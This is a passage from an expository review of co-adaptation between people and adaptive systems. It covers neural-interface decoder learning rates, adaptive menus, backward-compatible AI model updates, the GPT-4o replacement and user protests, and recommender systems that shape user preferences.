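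*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) reviews why neither the person nor the interface can do all the learning. Signals differ from person to person, and those from brain implants can drift within minutes, so a decoder that never changes may get worse. Learning to use a fixed interface can take hours or days, and over 40% of people with upper-limb prostheses give them up, partly because the devices are hard to use. But an adaptive decoder can only work with signals that the person can control. In a study of 168 beginners using a brain-wave interface, 22% could not control it efficiently even though the decoder adapted.

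Two learners can also interfere with each other, because both react to the same error. Suppose a cursor moves at 80% of the right speed. The person could fix this by producing 25% more muscle activity, or the decoder could fix it by amplifying the signals 25% more. If both happen at once, the cursor moves at 125% of the right speed. If both then correct fully again, it drops back to 80%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If the decoder had made only a quarter of its correction, the first step would have brought the cursor to about 106%.

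### The smoothed update

A common way to keep a decoder from changing too abruptly is to average each new version with the old one:

D(new) = α × D(old) + (1 − α) × D(best fit)

D is the set of weights that converts signals into cursor velocity, and the best fit is the set that would have worked best on the most recent data. Madduri calls α the learning rate, but a high α makes the decoder adapt slowly because it keeps more of its old weights. Orsborn and colleagues (2012) developed this kind of update and called it SmoothBatch.

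Finding the best fit requires knowing what the person was trying to do. Madduri's calculation assumes the person is always trying to move the cursor toward the target. It looks for decoder weights that would have produced such movements, with a penalty for large weights. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment with one visible target, but in everyday use the decoder would have no such target to learn from.

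### Fourteen people and two speeds

Madduri's experiment at the University of Washington, which her team has since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested two values of α on 14 people with no known movement disorders. Each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and used muscle activity to make a cursor follow an unpredictably moving target. They completed 16 five-minute trials. Every trial began with random decoder weights, so participants had little control at first. The software was meant to update the decoder every 20 seconds but did so about every 18.

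Both decoders updated equally often, so they differed only in step size. The table shows what the two values of α imply. Its last row assumes that each best fit contains an independent random error.

| | Slow (α = 0.75) | Fast (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap to the best fit closed by each update | 25% | 75% |
| Time to close at least 90% of the gap if the best fit stays the same | 2.4 minutes | 36 seconds |
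| Variance of the decoder's random error, relative to that of a single best fit | 14% | 60% |

Tracking improved more during a trial with the slow decoder than with the fast one (p = 0.0001). With 14 people, this is the lowest p-value the test can produce, and it occurs only if the difference has the same sign for all 14, so the direction of the effect is clear despite the small sample. How far the effect generalizes is less clear, because the participants were 23 years old on average and practiced for only 80 minutes, less time than the exoskeleton wearers described earlier typically needed to become experts.

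In pilot tests that also included α = 0.5, only the fastest setting harmed control, and the other two gave similar results, so the result doesn't mean that slower is always better. Five-minute trials are also too short to test very slow decoders fairly. At α = 0.95, a decoder would need over 13 minutes to close 90% of the gap, so it would probably do badly for that reason alone.

The "slow" decoder may not have been slow relative to its users, either. Madduri notes that the participants' learning rate was unknown. If they needed five minutes to close 90% of their gap, R would be about 0.5 with the slow decoder and 0.1 with the fast one, so even the slow decoder would have learned faster than the participants.

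Another explanation, which Madduri suggests, is that slow adaptation may work better because random fluctuations in muscle activity affect it less. Under the table's assumption, the fast decoder retains about four times as much random variance, which could make the cursor harder to control even for someone whose behavior never changed.

### Did people learn less from the fast decoder?

Madduri estimated each person's encoder from every 20 seconds of data to find out whether the decoder's speed affected the people as well as the cursor. She used linear regression to predict muscle activity from the target's position and velocity and from the cursor's errors in both. Encoders changed less over a trial when the decoder was fast (p < 0.001). Madduri suggests that the decoder may have changed too quickly for people to match it. Tracking was also worse with the fast decoder, so people probably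 didn't change less because they had found a good strategy sooner.

But the regression may not measure what people did. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that encoder estimates from a closed loop reflect the joint system and don't uniquely identify the user's adaptation. Suppose a person's muscle activity is pure noise and the target stands still. If the decoder multiplies muscle activity by 2 to get the cursor's velocity, the velocity error is always −2 times the activity, and regressing activity on this error gives an encoder of −0.5. If the decoder's weight changes to 4, the estimate changes to −0.25, even though the person has no strategy and has changed nothing.

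Madduri's regression includes velocity error, so it could have this problem. It's hard to tell whether the resulting bias would make the difference between the fast and slow conditions look larger or smaller.

There is better evidence that people learned something during the experiment. Each combination of settings appeared once in each half of the session, and tracking error was lower in the second half. The decoder could not have carried this improvement over between trials, because it started each one with random weights. But this comparison combines both decoder speeds, so the claim that people learned less from the fast decoder still depends on the encoder estimates.

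A higher penalty on large weights made the decoder's weights smaller, so the same muscle activity moved the cursor less. Tracking didn't suffer, and the estimated encoders became larger, which suggests people made up for the weaker decoder by using their muscles more. This estimate has the same weakness, because a smaller decoder can look like a larger encoder in a regression. Cursor speed is easier to interpret. It was lower on average with the high penalty, so people did not compensate fully. Some mostly kept up their speed, while others mostly kept their effort the same.

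### Why the ratio of speeds isn't enough

Madduri's model of the loop explains why a fast decoder is risky. As in the game with the bar on a screen, each side has its own cost. In the simplest version, the target is at 1, the person produces a signal E, and the decoder multiplies it by D, so the cursor lands at D × E:

person's cost = (1 − D × E)² + λ × E²

decoder's cost = (1 − D × E)² + λ × D²

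The first term is the tracking error, and λ sets the penalty on effort or large weights. In each round, the person and the decoder each take a step that reduces their own cost, with step sizes a and b respectively. Madduri also uses α for these, but here a higher value means faster learning.

With λ = 0.5, the person and the decoder can rest at D = E = 0.71. If they start close to this point, each round multiplies the person's distance from it by 1 − 2a and the decoder's by 1 − 2b, where a and b are their step sizes. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the linearized model, and each side settles if its own step size is between 0 and 1. At b = 0.5, the decoder arrives in a single round. At b = 0.9, its multiplier is −0.8, so it swings back and forth across the resting point before settling. At b = 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2 and the swings grow, no matter how slowly the person learns.

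The speed ratio R therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. R is 1 when both step sizes are 0.5 and also when both are 1.1, but the first pair settles immediately and the second never does. Only the ratio mattered in the earlier cooking video example because both sides changed continuously, whereas learners that move in separate steps can overshoot.

At most other values of λ, the two sides affect each other's stability. Without any penalty, each round multiplies the error near D = E = 1 by 1 − 2(a + b), so the error shrinks only if the step sizes a and b add up to less than 1. If both are 0.6, either side would settle if the other stayed fixed, but together their multiplier is −1.4, so the swings grow. This is a more severe form of the collision in which the cursor went from 80% to 125% of the right speed.

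Removing the penalty also makes every pair with D × E = 1 equally good, so nothing returns the two sides to their earlier pair after a disturbance. Madduri concludes that the resting point is stable only if both costs include a penalty.

The model doesn't predict the value of α at which control suffers. In the model, the decoder diverges by itself at b = 1.1. The decoder in the experiment could not have done this, because the smoothed update never moves it past its best fit. Any overshoot had to come from the person and the decoder correcting the same error, or from noise in the best fit.

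### Should the two sides learn at the same speed?

In an earlier experiment, Müller and colleagues (2017) also found that a decoder can learn too fast. As Madduri describes it, people used a mouse to track a target in one dimension, and performance was best when the decoder's learning rate stayed within a certain range. The experiment confirmed a prediction from a model in which the person and the machine reduce a shared cost function.

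De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, explored a much wider range of speeds in simulation. The simulated person controls a two-dimensional cursor through eight signals from arm movements. Only the part of each movement that lies in one plane of this eight-dimensional space affects the cursor. The person gradually comes to favor the movements that have more effect, while the interface turns its plane toward the movements the person makes most. Unlike Madduri's decoder, this interface can adapt without data on where the target is.

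De Santis tried 20 learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.1 per step, for both the person and the interface, and ran all 400 combinations 20 times each. Equal rates gave the fastest convergence, and the angle between the person's main movements and the interface's plane averaged 0.9° at the end. The worst results came from pairing a fast interface with a very slow learner, or a very fast learner with a slow interface. An interface that was somewhat too slow mainly added time and reduced efficiency a little, while one that was too fast made the result unstable.

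This seems to favor an R of 1, which the collision example suggests is dangerous. Equal speeds caused little overshoot in the simulation because even the highest rate moved each side only a tenth of the way in one step. The decoder in Madduri's experiment moved 25% or 75% of the way at once. Matching speeds may therefore be safe as long as both sides take small steps.

The simulation is weaker evidence than an experiment, and its measure of success favors adaptive interfaces. Turning the interface toward the person's movements reduces the angle by definition, even if the cursor is no easier to aim. The model of the person reproduced the angles of ten real users only roughly, with a typical error of about 12°. De Santis notes that Igual and colleagues found the opposite in a reaching task using muscle signals, where unequal learning rates were more likely to lead to a stable equilibrium. So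 no general rule about matching speeds is well established.

### When faster updates help

Shanechi and colleagues (2016) updated a monkey's decoder with every recorded spike, the brief electrical pulse of a neuron. The monkey reached good control sooner than with decoders that updated in batches. Madduri acknowledges that, in contrast to her own result, many successful brain interfaces adapt quickly. She suggests that beginners may learn at a different rate from the more experienced users in those studies, and that learning rates may differ between signal types.

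The two findings may also conflict less than they seem to. A decoder can update with every spike, thousands of times more often than Madduri's, and still take tiny steps. If an experienced user's brain signals barely change during calibration, the user is quasi-static and the decoder can safely learn fast. Shanechi and colleagues measured how soon the monkey gained control, not how much it learned. A result from one monkey with an implant is also a poor guide to how a person would do with a new wristband.

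Over several days, whether the decoder keeps what it has learned matters more than how often it updates. Ganguly and Carmena (2009) kept the decoder fixed and recorded from the same neurons throughout. Their monkeys improved with practice, and each day they quickly regained both their skill and a stable pattern of neural activity. This kind of memory is of little use if the decoder is retrained from scratch each day.

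Silversmith and colleagues (2020) tested this with a paralyzed person who had an implant on the surface of the brain. When they carried each day's adapted decoder over to the next, the person developed stable control and could later add a mouse click without losing the ability to move the cursor. When they reset the decoder every day, performance got worse and the person had to relearn. Orsborn and colleagues (2014) also found that stable neural patterns can form while a decoder adapts. So a decoder can keep changing without destroying the user's skill, at least if it builds on its previous version. These studies lasted much longer than five minutes, but they involved only one person and a few monkeys.

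Adaptation on both sides has also worked without surgery. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes a six-hour experiment in which ten people used an interface that kept updating based on error-related potentials, the brain's responses to noticing a mistake. Decoding accuracy improved by about 20%, but that gain alone does not show whether the person, the decoder, or both learned.

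### Could a fixed decoder do just as well?

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) raise the same difficulty in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* and prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed decoder can achieve anything that co-adaptation can.

If the person learns fully, a well-chosen fixed decoder can do at least as well as one that adapts. Let L(E, D) be the average error when a person with encoder E uses decoder D, and let (E\*, D\*) be the pair with the lowest error among all the encoders the person could learn and all the decoders the designer could build. Co-adaptation always ends at one of the possible pairs, so its error can't be lower than L(E\*, D\*). A designer could install D\* at the start and never change it. The person's best response to D\* is E\*, so a person who learns fully will reach the lowest possible error without the decoder adapting.

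On this view, co-adaptation, in which each side improves in turn, is only one way to search for the best pair. A designer who finds D\* by calculation is a Stackelberg leader.

Merel and colleagues calculated such encoder-decoder pairs for a Kalman filter, a widely used decoder that combines each new signal with its previous estimate. They had to limit the encoder, because otherwise the best solution would be for neurons to fire infinitely fast. They also penalized activity patterns that differed too much from the person's natural ones. In simulations with up to 200 neural channels, different starting points led to different pairs with the same error, so there may be many equally good decoders.

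The experimenters then tested calculated decoders on people in a simulator. The participants learned to use them and performed better, as the theory predicted. But the experimenters had specified the neural signals and noise themselves, so they knew far more about the encoder than they would with a real brain.

The usual reply is that nobody knows D\* in advance, because finding it requires knowing how noisy the signals are, what the person is trying to achieve, and which encoders the person can learn. Merel and colleagues accept this but point out that co-adaptation faces the same problems. If a designer is wrong about the user's goal, an adaptive decoder may also end up at a poor pairing of encoder and decoder. That is fair, though an adaptive decoder at least gathers information about the user as it runs.

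Assuming that the user learns the interface fully is equally demanding. In De Santis's simulations, simulated users who made realistic sequences of movements with a fixed interface ended up at an average angle of 40° or more from its plane, because they settled into habits that worked well enough. Madduri also cites Oby and colleagues (2019), who found that gradual changes to a decoder helped subjects master interfaces that were hard to learn at first. If a person can learn E\* only by using easier decoders first, installing D\* from the start won't produce the best pair, and an adaptive decoder may do better.

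The theorem also assumes that the best pair stays the same. If an implant starts to pick up different neurons, the old D\* may no longer be the best choice, and the decoder has to change again. Even with stable signals, the theorem concerns only the error after learning is complete. A fixed decoder that is the best possible after a month of practice could still be worse than an adaptive one throughout the first week, when a frustrated user is deciding whether to keep the device.

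## What happens when software changes after people have learned to use it?

Madduri's decoders changed about every 18 seconds, too often for anyone to get used to one version. Office programs, medical software and chatbots often stay the same long enough for people to build habits around them, and then change.

A software change can cause three problems for people who have learned to use the earlier version. They may have to relearn where things are or how to ask for them. They may keep trusting the system in situations where it has become unreliable. They may also lose something they were attached to. Researchers have measured the first two problems in short experiments, but the evidence on the third comes mainly from public posts by people who were already upset.

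### Menus that rearrange themselves

A split menu places a few items above a dividing line, where they are quick to reach, and leaves the rest below in their usual order. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) compared three ways of choosing the top four items. The static menu always had the same four. The adaptable menu's top section started empty, and people could fill it themselves. In the adaptive menu, an algorithm filled two places with items the person had chosen often and two with items chosen recently.

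Twenty-seven students used all three menus. The selections came from a record of an administrative assistant's use of Microsoft Word, but the experimenters changed the labels so that knowing Word wouldn't help. For example, "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a menu of cities. The students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, and they could arrange the adaptable menu during the break.

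| Menu | First 200 selections | Second 200 selections | Liked best by | Most frustrating for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 seconds | 307 seconds | 4 people | 10 people |
| Adaptable | 411 seconds | 319 seconds | 15 people | 1 person |
| Adaptive | 354 seconds | 332 seconds | 8 people | 15 people |

In the second round, the adaptive menu was about 8% slower than the static one, but the static menu had an unusual advantage. The experimenters had filled it with the four items that participants would select most often, which a designer would rarely know in advance.

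People did well without that knowledge when they arranged the menu themselves. The 22 who arranged the adaptable menu to suit the task took 301 seconds in the second round, compared with 302 for the static menu and 327 for the adaptive one. The published averages imply that the other five took about 398 seconds with the adaptable menu and 353 with the adaptive one. Four of those five used the adaptable menu first, so part of that gap comes from a lack of practice. Still, an adaptive menu may be better than a fixed one that nobody has arranged well.

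Arranging the menu took an average of 142 seconds. The arranged menu then saved 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so users would recover the time spent arranging it after about 1,100 selections, or about five months at the assistant's pace. If a new release rearranged the menus before then, the user would have lost time overall.

An adaptive menu that predicts the next choice more accurately can still be slower to use, because people learn where items are. When the menu moves one item up, it moves another down, and some of the items in between shift by one place. The user then has to read the menu even when the prediction is right.

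Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed menu has the wanted item at the top 60% of the time. The user remembers where items are and takes 1 second to reach one at the top and 1.6 seconds to reach one elsewhere, an average of 1.24 seconds. An adaptive menu has the wanted item at the top 75% of the time, but the user has to read the menu instead of relying on memory. That takes 1.3 seconds for an item at the top and 2 seconds for one elsewhere, an average of about 1.48 seconds. Even with perfect predictions, the average would still be 1.3 seconds, slower than the fixed menu.

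This disadvantage should be smaller for beginners, who haven't yet learned where items are. Several participants found the adaptive menu fast "before you know where things are really". Findlater and McGrenere also cite an earlier experiment by Greenberg and Witten in which people found names in a telephone directory faster with an adaptive menu, perhaps because few people memorize a directory.

### Copying instead of moving

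Software can also copy a useful button to a special area and leave the original where it was. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, tested this with 23 people, using a modified version of Word with an extra toolbar. The toolbar contained the button they needed either 50% or 70% of the time. Its contents either followed a simple rule, showing the eight most recently used buttons, or changed at random.

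Higher accuracy cut the average time for a set of 60 clicks from 197 to 177 seconds. Predictability made no significant difference to speed, with averages of 188 seconds for the simple rule and 186 for random changes. But accuracy and predictability both made people feel more in control, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

People were also more likely to use the toolbar when it was more accurate. When it contained the right button, they used it 71% of the time at the lower accuracy and 86% at the higher one. The toolbar's share of all clicks therefore rose from about 35% to 60%, a much bigger increase than the one in accuracy. A system that often guesses wrong loses some of the benefit of its correct guesses because people check them less often.

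Eye-tracking of 16 participants suggests that predictability helped a little. People looked at the toolbar in vain 41% of the time when it changed at random and 34% when it followed the rule, so they had some idea of when not to look. But each set of clicks lasted only a few minutes, and a predictable rule might help more after months of use.

The original buttons never moved in this experiment, which probably explains why unpredictability did so little harm. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), an earlier paper by Gajos and three of the same colleagues, compared copying buttons with moving them. Users were significantly faster with the interface that copied buttons than with one that never changed. The interface that moved buttons gave no significant gain in speed, and users complained that it was unstable.

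Some systems adapt without disturbing people's habits. In *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System* (Cheamanunkul and Freund, 2014), 15 people played a writing game with a recognizer that adjusted to each person's letters after every three to five new examples. It moved toward the way they already wrote, so they had nothing to relearn. To separate the recognizer's improvement from the people's, the researchers ran the same handwriting through a recognizer that never changed. The adaptive version transmitted more information per second, but its advantage stopped growing after about ten sessions. People also improved as measured by the fixed recognizer, mainly because they wrote faster.

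### More accurate models that err in new places

A user can see that a menu item has moved, but not that a model has started to make different mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to the hospital. It is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Until she notices, she may make worse decisions than she did with the old model.

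Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old model's correct answers:

compatibility score = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 85. If the new model is right in 68 of the original 80 and in 17 of the other 20, the score is 68/80, or 0.85. The new model has corrected 17 errors and introduced 12.

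The experiment's payoffs show how much those 12 errors can matter. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16 cents, and solving the case without the advice earned nothing. Suppose a user has learned exactly which 80 cases to trust and keeps accepting the advice in them after the update.

| Model | Accuracy | Compatibility score | Earnings from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
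| Old | 80% | – | $3.20 |
| New, without new errors | 85% | 1 | $3.20 |
| New, with 12 new errors | 85% | 0.85 | $0.80 |

The last figure is 68 × 4 cents minus 12 × 16 cents. The 17 corrected errors earn the user nothing yet, because the user still ignores the advice in those cases. Once the user has learned the new pattern of errors, either version of the new model is worth $3.40.

The incompatible update is therefore worthwhile only if the user handles enough cases with the new model before another disruptive update arrives. The user loses 2.4 cents per case before relearning and gains 0.2 cents per case afterward. If relearning takes 25 cases, it costs 60 cents, and the user needs another 300 cases to recover that amount.

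In the experiment, online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers couldn't learn the task, only where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares, workers did better than with the old model. When it also introduced new errors, they did worse than with the old model, although their performance stabilized as they learned the new pattern.

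This is direct evidence that misplaced trust causes losses, but the game may exaggerate them. A doctor knows some medicine and might recognize bad advice, whereas these workers could check Marvin's answers only by doing the work themselves. A smaller penalty for mistakes would also have reduced the losses.

Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict deaths in the hospital, first on 200 patients and then on 5,000. Its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was 0.40, meaning the new version was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The training data grew 25-fold, and a more routine update might preserve more of the old version's correct predictions.

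The researchers' remedy is to give extra weight during training to cases that the old model got right:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

The score treats all new errors alike, although an error does no harm if the user would have checked that case anyway. If the user in the example had always checked five of the 12 new errors, only the other seven would have caused losses. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the penalty to each user. This change improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by an average of about 13% in one set of tests, but the benefit varied widely between users.

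### New prompts for a better model

After some upgrades, old habits still work but new ones work better. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that first had GPT-4 rewrite the prompt. People made at least ten attempts and did not know which version they had.

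Images from DALL-E 3 were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity measure, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Its users' prompts were also 24% longer. The researchers ran each group's prompts through the other group's model to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts.

| Prompts written for | Images made by | Gain over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
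| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |

Someone who kept writing prompts for the old model would therefore have received about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adapting their prompts, which they could not have done in advance because the new prompts brought no clear benefit on the old model.

Automatically rewriting users' prompts was a poor substitute for this learning. It removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning when the user wanted an exact copy of an image. Rewriting might work better when the user has a less specific goal.

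The median participant finished in 22 minutes, so this kind of relearning can be very fast compared with the months between named releases. But nobody switched models during the experiment. The experiment measured the value of adapting to a new model, not how hard adapting is for someone with months of practice on the old one.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Users lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025), and their existing GPT-4o chats opened in the new model. GPT-5 also had a router that, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), chose between two models for each query, so consecutive answers could come from different models.

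Thousands of users complained, and OpenAI reversed course within days. On August 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was again available by default to all paying users. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. He also said ChatGPT would start showing which model had answered, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

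OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for the reversal. Some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The first reason is about the time it takes to relearn, while the second is closer to attachment.

OpenAI announced the final removal on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13. By then, 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. The share among paying users was presumably higher, since only they had regained access to it. The figure suggests that six months was enough for most people to move on, but it doesn't show whether they had come to like the new models or had just accepted the default.

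Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o examined what the protesters missed about GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covered 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify eight months of posts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 11% mentioned personalized support or a history of working together.

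Attachment was therefore a more common complaint than lost work, at least among people who joined a protest. Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o, how strongly they felt or how long their distress lasted. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and people may dramatize their feelings in public. Measuring these effects would require following a representative group of users, including those who never post, from before a replacement until well after it.

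It is also unclear how much of what people missed was a real difference between the models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, found no earlier study that had tested the protesters' claims. It suggests that research on companion apps supports seeing the protest as grief rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. That may explain some posts, but OpenAI's account includes people who needed time to move their work. A person grieving for a model can also be right that its successor writes differently.

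Advance notice did not prevent a second protest. Wu found that posting peaked around the final removal in February 2026, above its August level. Those still using GPT-4o by then may have been the most attached, and this time they had less reason to expect a reversal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some were building their own versions of it.

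Lack of choice may have been a grievance in itself. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. But the first group contained only 31 posts, and people who think in terms of rights may be more likely to use those words.

The August protest also delayed GPT-4o's removal. OpenAI had planned to replace the model at once but kept it available for another six months. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment to a model can shorten the time regulators have to control how it behaves. If so, a developer that waits for people to settle into one version may find the next change harder to make, even if it corrects a fault.

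## How do recommenders and preferences move each other in models?

The users who wanted GPT-4o back may have acquired a taste for its style by using it. Recommenders can change tastes too. Someone who keeps seeing cooking videos may come to enjoy them, and a recommender that models tastes as fixed will count this as evidence that she liked them all along.

In a mathematical model, the modeler can separate the tastes a recommender discovered from those it created, because the modeler knows what the user wanted at the start. But the modeler has to assume a rule for how each suggestion changes the user's tastes, and different rules lead to different conclusions.

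### A recommender that assumes fixed tastes

Lankireddy and colleagues describe each item with a list of numbers, w, that measure features such as how funny a video is and how much news it contains. A second list, ψ, gives the user's taste for each feature. The user's average rating of an item is w·ψ, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The recommender receives only noisy ratings and keeps an estimate, θ, of ψ.

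In each round, the recommender first picks an item at random, with better odds for items that it expects the user to like:

chance of item k = e^(a × w(k)·θ) / (sum of e^(a × w(j)·θ) over all items j)

The number a controls how much the recommender explores. At a = 0, it is equally likely to show any item, and when a is large, it nearly always shows the item with the highest predicted rating.

The user then rates the item, and the recommender refits θ to all the ratings it has ever received. This amounts to a small correction:

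θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 1/(t+1) × G⁻¹ × w × (rating − w·θ(t))

The bracket is the prediction error, and the matrix G adjusts for how often the recommender has shown each kind of item. A rating from the first day counts as much as one from today, so each new rating moves the estimate less than the one before. Equal weighting is sensible if tastes never change, but tastes do change in this model, and outdated ratings keep their full weight.

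Finally, the user's taste moves toward whatever the recommender has just shown:

ψ(t+1) = ψ(t) + β(t) × (w − ψ(t))

The sensitivity β(t) shrinks over time, on the grounds that early experiences shape preferences most. The ratio of the two speeds is

ρ = the long-run value of β(t) ÷ 1/(t+1)

In the model, ρ plays the role of R. At ρ = 1, the user's taste is roughly the average of everything the recommender has shown. Recent suggestions have more influence when ρ is higher, and the original taste lasts longer when it is lower.

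Using stochastic approximation, Lankireddy and colleagues find that θ equals ψ wherever this loop settles. The recommender therefore ends up predicting users' tastes correctly even though its assumption about users is false, but it may have produced those tastes itself.

### What the speed ratio changes

Lankireddy and colleagues compared a slower user (ρ = 0.01) with a faster one (ρ = 10) from the same starting point. With the slower user, the estimate followed the user's taste so closely that the two paths overlapped. With the faster user, the paths looked very different, but both runs ended at the same point. As with the spam filter and the spammers, relative speed changes the path but not the set of possible resting points.

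This leaves open whether ρ affects which resting point a user reaches. The comparison couldn't settle that because it used a = 3, and the same three items apparently had only one resting point even at a = 7.

A smaller example with two items shows that ρ can matter. Let x be how much more the user likes comedy than news, from −1 to 1, and let y be the recommender's estimate of x. With a = 4, the averaged equations are approximately

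dx/ds = ρ × (tanh(2y) − x)

dy/ds = x − y

Here tanh(2y) is the chance of a comedy video minus the chance of a news video. Both sides slow down as ratings accumulate, so s is the natural logarithm of the number of suggestions. The equations leave out noise and assume that the recommender's past mix of videos resembles its current one.

There are three resting points: a strong taste for comedy (x = 0.96), an equally strong taste for news (x = −0.96), and equal liking for both. The third is unstable, although Lankireddy and colleagues state that every resting point in their model is stable. Near it, a small preference x that the recommender has estimated correctly grows at a rate of ρ × (a/2 − 1), which is positive whenever a is above 2.

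Suppose the user mildly prefers comedy (x = 0.3), but a relative watched news on her account for the first 100 suggestions, so the estimate is −0.2.

| Suggestions so far | Taste, ρ = 0.1 | Estimate, ρ = 0.1 | Taste, ρ = 10 | Estimate, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.83 | −0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.94 | −0.89 |
| 10 million | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

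At ρ = 0.1, the recommender corrects its mistake before the mistake affects her much. At ρ = 10, she gets used to news first, and her new ratings then confirm the wrong estimate. The outcome switches at a ρ slightly above 1. In both cases the estimate is close to her taste after 10,000 suggestions, so an engineer who checked only prediction accuracy would see little difference.

The switch requires an initial error. If the estimate starts at zero, as in the original model, these equations lead to comedy at every ρ.

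In the table, her taste at ρ = 0.1 is only halfway to its resting point after 10 million suggestions, which would take about 270 years at 100 a day. If a user's tastes change slowly, the resting points are therefore of little use for predicting what she will like in her lifetime.

In the model, the recommender slows down at the same rate as the user. A deployed recommender that kept its step size constant would become faster and faster relative to a user whose tastes were settling.

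### Exploration and shared recommenders

When a = 0, the recommender shows every item equally often, and every user's taste drifts to the average of all the items, wherever it started. When a is large, users drift toward particular items, and their starting taste helps determine which. The change can be abrupt. In a simulation with three items, users with three different starting tastes ended up at the same point when a was 7, but at different points when a was 8.

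In this model, exploration keeps the recommender from trapping users in filter bubbles, where each sees only a narrow range of content, but it also erases the differences between users.

Users also affect one another when they share a recommender. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, each user has a description, such as a list of known characteristics, and the recommender learns one set of parameters for all users. In one simulation, two users had almost identical descriptions but different tastes. When the second accounted for only 2% of visits, the recommender treated both alike and their tastes converged. When each accounted for 49% of visits, the recommender had enough data to tell them apart, and their tastes stayed different. An occasional user's tastes may therefore drift toward those of a frequent user with a similar description.

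In a simulation with 100 users and random descriptions, about 70 users came to prefer the same item. When the researchers restricted the descriptions so that the estimate could match everyone's tastes, all 100 did. A designer could impose this restriction by adding a constant to each description. The researchers suggest that the recommender could not personalize for so many people, and that its task became easier as their tastes converged.

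### Opinions with an anchor

In this model, nothing pulls users back to their original tastes. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, add such a pull. One user has an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single issue, and every article argues for one side (+1) or the other (−1):

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article's position

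The weights α, β and γ add up to 1, and β is now a constant weight on the current opinion. The user clicks with probability 1/2 + (opinion × position)/2, so someone who fully agrees with an article always clicks. With probability 1 − ε, the recommender shows the side that has had the higher share of clicks so far, and otherwise it shows the other side.

The average opinion settles at one of two points:

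final opinion = (α × original opinion ± γ × (1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

One of the paper's simulations uses α = γ = 0.15, ε = 0.05 and an original opinion of 0.3. The formulas then give these averages:

| | Random articles | Mostly articles in favor | Mostly articles against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final opinion | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Share of articles clicked | 50% | 77% | 64% |

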